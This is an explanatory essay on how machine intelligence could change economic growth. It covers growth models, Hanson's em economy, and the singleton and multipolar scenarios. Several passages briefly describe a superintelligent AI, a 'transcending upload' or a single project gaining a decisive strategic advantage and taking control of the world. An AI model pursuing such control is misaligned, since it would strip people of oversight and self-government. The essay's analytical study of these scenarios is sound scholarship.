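# How advanced machine minds could change economic growth: the singleton, multipolar and emulation scenarios

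## Growth, machine labour and the three pictures

The economics of machine intelligence is the study of how growth, wages and political power would change if machines did most or all of the work that people do now. Three scenarios dominate the subject. In the *singleton* scenario, a single agency gains lasting control of the world. In the *multipolar* scenario, many machine minds compete and none of them wins. In the *emulation* scenario, the workers are computer copies of particular human brains. Many economists nevertheless expect growth to stay near its usual pace, because the tasks that machines do badly would hold back the rest of the economy.

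These arguments were made before the machines they concern existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good described a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if copied brains arrived before we designed human-level machines. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) presented a formal growth model in which machines both assist workers and replace them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the single-agency outcome in *What is a Singleton?* (2005).

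In 2008 Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, over whether one AI project could outrun the rest of the world. Yudkowsky set out his side at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Mainstream economists took up the subject later. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek note that a 2013 survey of "singularity" models predates the profession's work on the question.

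### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially, and its doubling time, the number of years its output takes to double, stays the same. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time. At 4.3% a year, which Hanson takes as the familiar rate for the world economy, output doubles in about 16 years. At 2%, it doubles in 35 years, and at 30%, a common threshold for "explosive growth", in a little over two and a half years.

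Trammell and Korinek start from the two "Kaldor facts", named after the economist Nicholas Kaldor, which have long held in industrial economies: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share (the part of total income that goes to wages) hardly changes. But growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites Kremer's model as a case of growth that feeds on itself. The long-run record therefore contains at least one precedent for a large acceleration, which would seem implausible judging by the last century alone.

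### How machines and workers combine

A production function is a formula that gives output for any quantity of inputs. A standard one has two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L, with a multiplier A for technology:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

If α is one third, close to capital's share of income today, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by about 26%. Doubling them again adds another 26%, but takes twice as many new machines. Doubling machines and workers together doubles output. So each machine added to a fixed workforce raises output by less than the one before, and sustained growth per person needs technology that makes workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek put that improvement at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

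How much the limit matters depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can replace each other, like two brands of lorry. Complements make each other more valuable, like a lorry and a driver. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms shift their mix of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. If it is above one, the inputs are "gross substitutes" and growth can continue through increases in the plentiful one alone. If it is below one, they are "gross complements" and the scarce one limits growth. The formula above assumes an elasticity of exactly one. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the elasticity between capital and labour today is one or lower.

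The same measure applies to tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model output as the joint result of many tasks with an elasticity below one, which they call a "weak link" production function. For example, if machines and people each do half of all tasks and the elasticity is one half, raising the machines' output from 1 to 10 while the people's stays at 1 raises total output from 1 to only 1.8. Raising the machines' output to a million still leaves the total just short of 2. If the tasks were perfect substitutes, the same increases would raise total output to 5.5 and then to half a million.

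A machine can both complement human labour and substitute for it. In Hanson's model every job complements every other, so a computer that does one job well makes people in the remaining jobs more valuable. But the computer can also replace the person doing that job. Wages therefore depend a good deal on how many jobs remain for people.

### Why ideas get harder to find

Technology has a production function too, with researchers as the input. Ord sets out the version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

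dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which technology A improves. L is the number of researchers, δ is their productivity, and λ, which is at most one, allows for duplicated effort when many people work at the same time. The most important term here is β, which represents what Ord calls "fishing-out", where researchers catch the easy ideas first and each further advance takes more work than the last. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. On Jones's account, growth has stayed exponential because the population also grew exponentially, supplying ever more researchers.

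Now hold research effort fixed, choose units so that the constants equal one, and write S for the level reached, whether of technology in general or of one AI system's ability. The equation shrinks to

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

and β alone decides the shape of growth. Starting from S = 1, three values of β give three different regimes.

| β | Regime | S at time t | Time taken by the first, second and third doubling |
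|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | sub-exponential | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 0 | exponential | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| −1 | hyperbolic | 1/(1 − t) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 |

Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before it. When β is one half, that factor is about 1.4, so growth continues but slows. When β is zero, every doubling takes the same time. When β is negative, each doubling is faster than the last. In the bottom row, the doubling times (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) add up to 1, so S passes every finite number before t = 1.

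The net β can fall below zero even if ideas get harder to find, because research effort can grow. When the researchers are software, a higher S also means more or faster researchers, and this gain may outweigh the added difficulty.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes growth would actually reach infinity. Some limit would bend the curve before the predicted date, much as crowding bends the exponential growth of an animal population into an S-shape, but the hyperbola could still describe a long stretch of progress before then. He also notes that growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. If dS/dt equals S × log S, the growth rate rises past every bound, yet S is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion, and call one that reaches infinity at a particular time "Type II". The simple equation with β cannot produce a Type I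 explosion, since any β below zero leads to infinity. A model's predicted date for a singularity may therefore depend more on the choice of formula than on anything known about research.

### Labour that factories can make

Capital grows through saving, as part of each year's output becomes the next year's machines. Human labour does not grow with output in this way, and in rich countries higher incomes have not led to larger families. Trammell and Korinek base their account of modern growth on this difference, which makes labour scarce relative to capital and so limits output.

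For most of history the link did exist. More food meant more surviving children, more people meant more ideas, and better ideas meant more food. This loop stopped when greater output no longer led to more births. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises Tom Davidson's 2021 work on long-run growth, in which AI systems take the place of people. The loop could then start again, because more ideas would let factories produce more AI systems, which would generate more ideas.

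A machine that can do a person's whole job fills the role of labour while accumulating like capital. Trammell and Korinek work out the consequence for the extreme case of perfect substitution:

Y = AK + BL

Here B is the productivity of human workers, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays fixed but is high enough that saving more than replaces worn-out machines, saving alone makes output grow exponentially, without new technology. If A rises, growth speeds up, so the robots might double in number one year and triple the next. In both cases the labour share falls towards zero, because BL stays constant while AK grows. Perfect substitution is a strong assumption, and much of the disagreement about growth is over how close real machines could come to it.

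Hanson argued in 1994 that the number of copied brains could grow as fast as factories turned out new brains and bodies, provided someone paid for them, because a copy needs no childhood or training. Human births have a maximum rate, so he reasoned that once an economy grows faster than people can have children, wealth per person has to rise, at least until raw materials or new ideas run short. With manufactured workers, wealth per person would no longer have to rise, because the number of workers could grow as fast as the economy.

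### Emulation, singleton and multipolar world

A whole brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular scanned human brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Hanson earlier called it an "upload". In his description, scientists learn how small parts of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, change state in response to their inputs. They then take a whole brain apart, record each part's state and connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. He compares this to moving a program to a new computer language without understanding what the program does. Designed AI, which includes today's language models, is machine intelligence that engineers build or train without copying any particular brain.

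Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart could all qualify. Bostrom also counts a universal moral code if its followers enforce it and it coordinates them well enough to act as one. A singleton may hold many agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. But a world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

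A multipolar world is one in which no single agency gains such control and several powerful ones interact. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's notes on the eleventh chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, says that predicting such a world also requires knowing how the agents will deal with one another, as well as what each of them wants.

Emulation is a technology for making machine workers, while "singleton" and "multipolar" describe who holds power. An economy of emulations or of designed AI could have one ruler or many.

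| | One controller | Many powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Emulations** | Bostrom's "transcending upload" that takes over the world | Hanson's competing uploads |
| **Designed AI** | Yudkowsky's self-improving AI inside one project; Bostrom's superintelligent machine | Hanson's growth model, with AIs as the machine workers |

The usual list of three scenarios has no separate entry for the top left cell, where an emulation is also a singleton. An example is what Bostrom calls a transcending upload, a biological mind that is moved to a computer, enhanced until it is superintelligent, and then comes to dominate the world. The growth model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998) fits both rows of the right-hand column. When Hanson announced the model on a mailing list, he defined machine intelligence as "uploads or AIs", and the equations are the same for both. The model belongs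 in the right-hand column because it assumes competitive markets.

A world can also move from one scenario to another. Bostrom thought that many separate powers might gradually come to support a singleton if their common problems grew pressing enough, perhaps after a catastrophe. He cites as precedents the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both grew out of world wars.

### Where the views part

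Much of the dispute is about whether machines can replace people in every task. If people must still do some necessary tasks, those tasks are the weak links that Aghion and colleagues describe, and they can hold growth down however good machines become at everything else. In a talk quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, the economist Tyler Cowen expected that smart machines would always complement human work, and that only whose work they complement would change. *Superintelligence 17* itself leans the other way, because once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see how the person could earn more than the machine costs to run. People would then need another source of income, through ownership or redistribution.

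Growth could also change when machines do the research. Yudkowsky analyses this in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a machine mind improves further by using its abilities to improve itself. Economists approach it through diminishing returns, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition under which feedback overcomes them.

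Even very fast progress would not determine who ends up in charge. A local takeoff, inside a single project, could give that project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. A distributed takeoff, spread across an economy of projects, would more likely leave many powers in place. Hanson expects a distributed takeoff, so he can forecast growth far above anything on record and still disagree with Yudkowsky about a singleton. His emulation scenario also assumes that copying a brain will prove easier than designing a mind of equal ability from scratch, and so will happen first.

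## Hanson's case that machine workers would speed up growth

Robin Hanson has two independent arguments for expecting an economy of machine workers to grow far faster than today's. The first is that the world economy has switched to much faster growth at least twice, so it could do so again. The second is a growth model in which machines can take over human jobs.

### Three eras of growth

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson divides the human past into foraging, farming and industrial eras. The foraging population grew from about 10,000 two million years ago to about 4 million just before farming began, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and world output in the industrial era has doubled about every 15 years. He treats growth within each era as fairly steady. The transitions between eras were quick by comparison,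 taking a few millennia for farming and a few centuries for industry.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 |

If the next switch resembled these two, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson puts the resulting doubling time at between a week and a month, but dividing his figure of fifteen years for the current doubling time by those factors gives a range of about three weeks to three months.

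The shorter figures probably come from an older paper. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. He first added together four exponential curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year curve matches no obvious era. It is there because a plain sum moves from one curve to the next too abruptly to fit the Industrial Revolution. He therefore tried a formula in which the speed of the changeover can vary:

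C = (x^r + y^r)^(1/r)

Here x is the old economy, y is the new one and C is total output. When r is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A large r makes the switch abrupt, and an r near zero makes it very slow. Three curves are now enough to fit the data. In the best fit, r is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry, which is so gradual that it is still only half complete. On this reading, the familiar 15-year doubling time is a blend of old and new growth, and the industrial curve alone doubles every 6.3 years.

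Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives 38 days and nine days, close to the month and the week in the 2008 article. The new fit in the older paper also changes the speed-ups, which now range from about 140 to 250. Hanson counts the growth of animal brains, which doubled every 34 million years, as an era before foraging. With these speed-ups, the next doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

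That result depends heavily on the formula for the changeover. The two formulas fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. But the plain sum of four curves implies a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, so estimates from the same data range from nine days to four years. Hanson's published forecasts moved across much of this range. In a mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In the December 2000 version of the paper, he wrote of a doubling time of days, though he said the evidence only "weakly suggests" this.

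Hanson also checked what each fit would have predicted from the data up to 1900. The plain sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred formula forecast only 22-fold growth.

The 6.3-year industrial curve, on which the forecasts of a few weeks rest, has not predicted recent growth well. In the preferred fit, this curve overtakes the old economy in 2020, when the formula makes total growth the average of the old and new rates, or about 5.5% a year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. If we start instead from the 19 years of that doubling, the factors of 60 and 250 give doubling times of about four months and about four weeks.

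Predicting dates from the pattern is even harder. Hanson noted in 2008 that if each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next one is already overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the next era would begin around 2075.

### Rival readings of the same record

Roodman, who was then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, does without eras. He fits a single equation to world output since 10,000 BC:

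growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is world output and s is a constant. B is −β in the notation of Jones's equation, so any value above zero makes growth hyperbolic. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. He also includes random shocks to growth at every moment, so an event such as an epidemic can delay all later growth. Even with these shocks, output in the fitted equation almost always reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had earlier put the date at 2052, plus or minus ten years.

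Roodman does not believe output will reach infinity, which physics rules out, but he thinks the direction of his curve may be informative. One objection is that growth in the leading economies has long been close to constant, with output per person in the United States growing by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman replies that constant growth is harder to explain than acceleration, since standard models produce it only when the modeller builds it in, whereas acceleration follows easily once people, capital and technology all increase one another. His point about theory is fair, but curves like his have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. By 2020, population growth was about 1% a year and falling.

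Hanson had tried a hyperbola on his own data and rejected it, because it missed by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. But the comparison favored his own curves, which each had eight adjustable numbers against three for a simple hyperbola, and a curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better. In a 2020 exchange with Ben Garfinkel, Roodman added that Hanson never specified how the errors around his curves should behave, and that without this there is no strict sense in which one curve fits better than another. Roodman also conceded that growth may speed up in bursts, because when he fitted his equation to data ending in 1700, output in 1820 was well above the prediction (a p-value of about 0.1).

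In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources for premodern growth and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that the rise continued an older trend, and he thought a one-off transition fit the evidence at least as well.

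In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that if output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. This is far too much, so growth must have been slower before AD 1 than after it. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and output only doubled between then and 1500, the same pace would imply growth of about 100-fold over the earlier period. That is quite believable, so the evidence for an acceleration would disappear.

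Poor data weaken Hanson's eras as well as Roodman's curve. Garfinkel called the three exponentials the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but thought it more likely that growth within each era was messy, with a rough upper limit. Christiano objected that three exponentials fit the better data since 1500 badly. For foraging, Hanson had only two population estimates before 10,000 BC, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. These are consistent with steady growth, implying doubling times of about 220,000 years before the second date and 250,000 after it, but two estimates are weak evidence. Hanson accepts that the early data are "pretty poor". In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he says a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago would be a serious problem for his model, and he cites archaeologists who now think the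 change was gradual.

Researchers also disagree about whether growth within the industrial era is exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by similar absolute amounts each year, so its percentage growth declines. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that these yearly amounts rose abruptly around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These findings would undermine the steady doubling times in Hanson's table. They would also support his idea that growth changes in jumps, although the jumps are much closer together than his eras.

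Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, tries to estimate how likely these outcomes are. He leans towards explaining past growth by the feedback loop between ideas and population. Part of his evidence is Kremer's finding that, among five regions long cut off from one another, the ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched the ranking by population in 10,000 BC. Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880 and thinks that AI able to replace researchers could restart it. If the Industrial Revolution was instead a single structural change, as most papers on long-run growth suppose, history gives less reason to expect AI to have this effect. Davidson estimates at least a 10% chance that AI will drive growth to 30% a year this century. He gets this by combining a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time with a chance of more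 than one in three that explosive growth follows. He also estimates at least a 25% chance that growth will slow until the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

His numbers seem a better guide to what history can support than a forecast in weeks. The record makes it hard to rule out another large acceleration, but we cannot predict its size from two earlier speed-ups, one of them measured from guesses about prehistory.

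### Why labour

History also does not show what would cause growth to speed up, and Hanson was at first sceptical that any single invention could. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that competition soon uses up the extra profit from the best investments, so a technology speeds up the whole economy only if it improves the worst investment that people still find worth making. To do that, it must improve nearly every form of capital, because any input that lags behind becomes a bottleneck. He thought it possible, though not obvious, that all new technologies together would bring very fast growth in about a century and a half, and he found it hard to see how a single technology could do so sooner.

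Hanson thinks machine labour could be an exception, since nearly everything we make needs labour. In 2008 he noted that about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Even radical nanotechnology, by contrast, would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which was less than 10% of the American economy.

### The 2001 model

Hanson's formal model begins with a production function that has three inputs:

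Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^c

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is computers, and K is every other kind of capital, from roads to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by *a* per cent. Hanson sets *a* at 0.25, *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.02. Because these add up to only 0.77, doubling all three inputs raises output by 71%. Adding inputs therefore cannot sustain growth unless technology improves or computers get cheaper. He chose such strong diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative.

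He then lets machines do human work:

L = H + U

H is the number of human workers and U is the number of machines that can do a person's job. The model adds them together, so they are perfect substitutes. Ordinary computers, M, still complement labour. Both kinds of machine have the same price, which halves every two years.

At first nobody builds machine workers, because computers are more profitable doing ordinary computer work. As computers become cheaper and more plentiful, the earnings from one more computer fall while wages rise. Once the two are equal, building machines to do human jobs becomes profitable, and competition then ties wages to the price of computers.

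To find the growth rate, we need to know how fast each input grows. Write g for the growth rate of output, t for that of technology, n for that of the human population, and p for the rate at which computer prices fall. Investors keep adding ordinary capital until it earns the going rate of interest, and this makes K grow at the same rate as output, g. A computer has to earn enough to cover both the interest and its own loss of value. As the price falls, computers with smaller and smaller earnings become worth buying, so M grows at g + p. Adding the contributions together gives

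g = t + a×n + b×g + c×(g + p)

and solving for g gives the growth rate before machines take human jobs:

g = (t + a×n + c×p) / (1 − b − c)

Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1% a year and population grows by 1.5% a year. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year. The numerator is then 2.07% and the denominator is 0.48, so the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

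Once machines can take human jobs, total labour grows at g + p as well, since investors can build as many workers as they find profitable. The exponent *a* now joins *c*:

g = (t + (a + c)×p) / (1 − a − b − c)

The numerator rises to 10.4% and the denominator falls to 0.23, so the economy grows at 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. (These rates compound continuously, so the economy is 57% larger after one year.) The numerator is five times as large because falling computer prices now act on a share of 0.27 instead of 0.02. The denominator is about half as large because the economy can now produce labour, so each gain in output pays for more workers, who raise output again.

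Changing the assumptions shows which ones matter. The first three rows below are Hanson's cases, and the last two use the same formula with other computer prices.

| Assumption | Growth with machine workers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's main case | 45% | 18 months |
| Human-only work keeps a 5% share | 31% | 27 months |
| Exponents a fifth larger, technology growth lower to match | about 150% | under 6 months |
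| Computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 34 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

Some work may be reserved for humans, such as service for customers who value a real person. This slows growth but doesn't prevent the boom, whereas there would be no boom if computer prices stopped falling. With constant prices, the formula gives growth of 2.9% before machine workers and 4.3% after, so the ability to manufacture labour adds only about 1.4 percentage points by itself. Nearly all of the tenfold acceleration comes from applying the falling price of computers to the whole workforce.

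Hanson also tries a version of the model in which technology and computer prices depend on experience instead of following fixed paths. With the values he picks, each doubling of all the output ever produced raises technology by about 17%, and each doubling of all the computers ever made cuts their price by 46%. These values reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time, but if machines take over work worth less than 1% of output, which lowers *a* from 0.25 to 0.241, Hanson finds that the doubling time drops to 13 months (his rounded values give closer to 15). At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate climbs without end.

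This happens because more computers make computers cheaper, so people buy more of them, which lowers the price again. In the formula, this loop multiplies the computers' share of output by nine, so a tiny shift in shares is enough to eliminate the remaining diminishing returns. Hanson set this version aside to stay conservative. It also seems too fragile to use as a forecast in either direction, since changing one number by 0.01 moves the result from 16 years to no limit.

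### A rising tide over many jobs

In the simple model, computers suddenly become able to do every human job. To make the change gradual, Hanson ranks all jobs by how much better people are at them than machines. Machines do the jobs below a certain point in the ranking and people do those above it. As computers get cheaper, that point moves up.

In his example, people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile of the ranking as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines could then go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. That growth rate already assumes a boom, but with ordinary growth of 2.8% per person, the same equations still give about six years. The spread in people's advantage matters more. If it were a hundredfold rather than threefold, the change would take about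 15 years.

The 2008 article presents the same idea as a landscape. The height of the ground at each task is the human advantage at that task, and the sea covers the tasks that machines do best. As machines improve or get cheaper, the water rises and the shore moves inland. The shore moves slowly on a steep slope, but if the water reaches a wide plateau, a small rise floods a huge number of tasks. Hanson would expect a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were emulations, because a copied brain should be about as good as a person at most tasks. The ground would be steeper for machines with less even abilities. Even on a perfectly flat plateau, the equations imply that machines would take about three years to go from 25% of jobs to 75%, because the economy still has to acquire them.

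Growth in this version follows nearly the same formula as before, and Hanson gets a similar result when he separates hardware, software and education. But all his versions assume an elasticity of substitution of one, both between jobs and between inputs. With an elasticity below one, as in the weak-link models, the tasks that machines had not yet taken over would hold back growth much more.

### What the model leaves out

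Hanson lists several simplifications in his model, including the assumptions that capital never wears out and that investors can produce any amount of it instantly. The first assumption does not affect the growth rate. If capital wore out, investors would require a higher return and hold less of it, but capital would still grow in step with output, and the formula for g would stay the same.

The assumption of instant production is harder to defend. At 45% growth, ordinary capital such as power stations, factories and roads also has to double every 18 months. If a power station takes three years to build, the economy will be four times larger when it opens than when work began. Whether construction could keep up depends on physical technology. The research institute Forethought argues in *The Industrial Explosion* that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves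 about once a year if AI did all the thinking. If that is right, Hanson's 18-month doubling is feasible, though Forethought's estimate is for factories that do not exist. Forethought expects doublings in days or weeks only with mature nanotechnology, so the historical forecast of a few weeks would need a much larger technical advance than the model's 18 months.

Growth this fast would also depend on people's willingness to save. The model holds the interest rate constant while growth is steady, but the rate has to be much higher in the fast economy than in the slow one. In his 1998 article on singularities, Hanson put the return that savers require at about 3% plus the growth rate of consumption per person, which comes to roughly 47% a year at the model's growth rate. Investment in very productive machine workers could earn that much, but projects that earned less would lose their funding.

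Most of the result, however, depends on the fall in computer prices, which the model takes as given. The price must cover everything a machine worker needs. For a desk job this might be little more than computing hardware, but a plumber also needs a body, and the cost of bodies has not historically halved every two years. If it is more realistic to assume that prices for the whole workforce fall half as fast, growth drops from 45% to 25%. Hanson would answer that a faster economy would also improve computers faster, so the assumed fixed rate could be too slow as easily as too fast.

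### The forecast for 2025

Hanson knew that readers might dismiss growth of 45%, so he cited his historical work in support in the 2001 paper. He wrote that the median prediction of that work was a transition around 2025 to an economy that doubles every one to two years. He added that, if price trends continued, hardware as powerful as a human brain would also become cheap in roughly 2025.

Doubling every one to two years means growth of between 41% and 100% a year. Davidson puts average world growth since 1900 at about 3%, and nothing close to a tenfold acceleration had appeared by late 2026. Half the probability lies after the median date, so missing it by a year or two is only weak evidence against the method. The date was never robust, since the revised paper of 2000 gave possible dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on the fit and on which earlier era was used as the guide. In his later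 blog post, Hanson wrote only of "a century or so".

The 2001 model gives no date. It describes what happens after machines become cheaper than people across most jobs, which had not happened by late 2026. In the version with many jobs, though, growth picks up earlier, while machines are still taking over the jobs in the ranking. A long period in which machines took over much of human work but growth stayed near 3% would therefore count against the model.

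## The emulation picture, an economy of copied human minds

Hanson sketched an economy of copied brains, or ems, in 1994 and expanded on it in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). His 2001 growth model counts machine workers only as units of labour. In the book they have the personalities of their human originals, which lets him apply ordinary economics and psychology to a society of machines. He assumes that ems arrive within about a century, before comparable designed AI, and that nobody by then understands the brain well enough to redesign it. An employer can copy an em, change its speed and make small adjustments, but cannot take its mind apart and recombine the pieces.

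### How copying lowers wages

The 1994 argument starts with an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with nothing and live on what it earned. She agrees if she thinks such a life is worth living, and may agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its hardware, as long as wages are high enough to repay the loan. So she has reason to allow another copy whenever the going wage is above the lowest income she would accept.

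Suppose an em lawyer costs $2 for each hour it works, including hardware, energy, cooling, space and loan repayments, and that this also covers the hours when it rests. There are 1,000 lawyers and they earn $40 an hour, so a new copy brings in $38 an hour more than it costs. As copies multiply, each extra lawyer finds less valuable work to do, and the wage falls. In this example, the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples.

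| Lawyers | Hourly wage | Hourly gain from one more copy | Total pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40 | $38 | $40,000 |
| 4,000 | $20 | $18 | $80,000 |
| 16,000 | $10 | $8 | $160,000 |
| 100,000 | $4 | $2 | $400,000 |
| 400,000 | $2 | $0 | $800,000 |

Copying stops at 400,000 lawyers, because another copy would earn less than it costs to run. A human lawyer who needs $15 an hour to live would have quit when there were about 7,000. If demand for legal work were weaker, so that the wage halved each time the number of lawyers doubled, copying would stop at 20,000 lawyers, but the wage would still end at $2. Demand therefore affects how many copies are made but not the final wage, which is set by the cost of running a copy. That cost would keep falling as computers improved, as Hanson agreed when a questioner raised the point after his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*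 (2012).

Although each lawyer in the table earns 95% less, lawyers as a group earn 20 times as much, which is how Hanson can forecast very low wages in a very rich economy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to AI workers in general. If labour grows much faster than the buildings, machines and other capital it works with, each additional worker adds less output. If other capital grew as fast as the number of copies, wages would take longer to fall.

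Hanson's conclusion depends on enough ems being willing to copy themselves and on those ems competing. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because copies of one willing lawyer can fill the whole profession. Most people might refuse to live on such wages, but others would then do the work. Lenders would also look for the people most willing to work hard for little, because their copies would be the most likely to repay their loans. Hanson does not expect this selection to produce the greatest possible hardship, because an em too poor to work well would be a bad investment.

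Competition is less certain, because all the copies of one person have a shared interest in keeping their numbers down. Hanson allowed in 1994 that families of copies might decide centrally how many to make, but he expects rivalry between families to stop them from limiting their numbers. In the book, once 1,000 people have become ems and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, nearly all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. That still leaves a wide range, and a reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor asks whether ems would earn 1% more than subsistence or 50% more, and reads Hanson as hinting at the latter. At 50% more, an em would have a third of its income to spare and a very different life from one with almost nothing to spare.

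Copying would also remove most differences in pay. Lawyers earn more than janitors today partly because fewer people can do legal work, but the best em lawyer would be as plentiful as any other em. Hanson expects employers to respond by hiring more lawyers and fewer janitors.

### Few originals and short-lived copies

If every mind costs the same to copy, employers will want the best ones. In 1994 Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. He put the number of originals at about 300 in his 2012 talk, and in *The Age of Em* about 1,000 people supply most of the workforce. He calls all the copies of one person a "clan". In the book's introduction, he compares typical ems to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state, and expects them to be workaholics who love their jobs. A clan would be legally responsible for what its members did. It could also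 advise them on choices such as a career or spouse, using the experience of many near-identical lives.

Training becomes cheap because only one em has to go through it. If a course costs $10,000 and the employer makes a million copies of the graduate, the training costs one cent per worker. Copies can also divide up a job they already understand. In an example from the 2012 talk, a programmer designs a large system and splits into several copies. Each copy takes one part and splits again. When the parts are finished, most of the copies end and one remains to test the whole system.

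Hanson calls a copy made for a single task a "spur". It works for an hour or a few hours and then ends, or retires to a much slower speed. He estimates that spurs cost a half or a third as much as workers who carry on, presumably because nobody has to pay for their nights and leisure. The drawback is that what a spur learns is lost when it ends or retires. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work. In one of his examples, a plumber splits into 1,000 copies each morning, and each copy does a two-hour job. All but one of them then end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers working only two hours a day, but 2,000 of the roughly 2,022 paid plumber-hours each day are work.

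Most people would be reluctant to end after two hours. Hanson thinks ems would see this as choosing not to remember an afternoon, and in 1994 he compared it to being too drunk to recall a party. His argument doesn't require every em to agree, because those who saw it as death would refuse to make spurs and would then make up a smaller part of the workforce.

### Speed, cities and the length of the era

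Faster hardware runs an em faster. Hanson expects the cost to rise in proportion to speed, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. At 1,000 times human speed, which he takes as typical, an em costs 1,000 times as much per calendar hour but does 1,000 hours of work in that time. Managers would run faster than their staff, which would make large firms easier to coordinate. In a firm of 341 people, for instance, one em running 21 times faster could replace the top 21 managers and remove the need for meetings between them.

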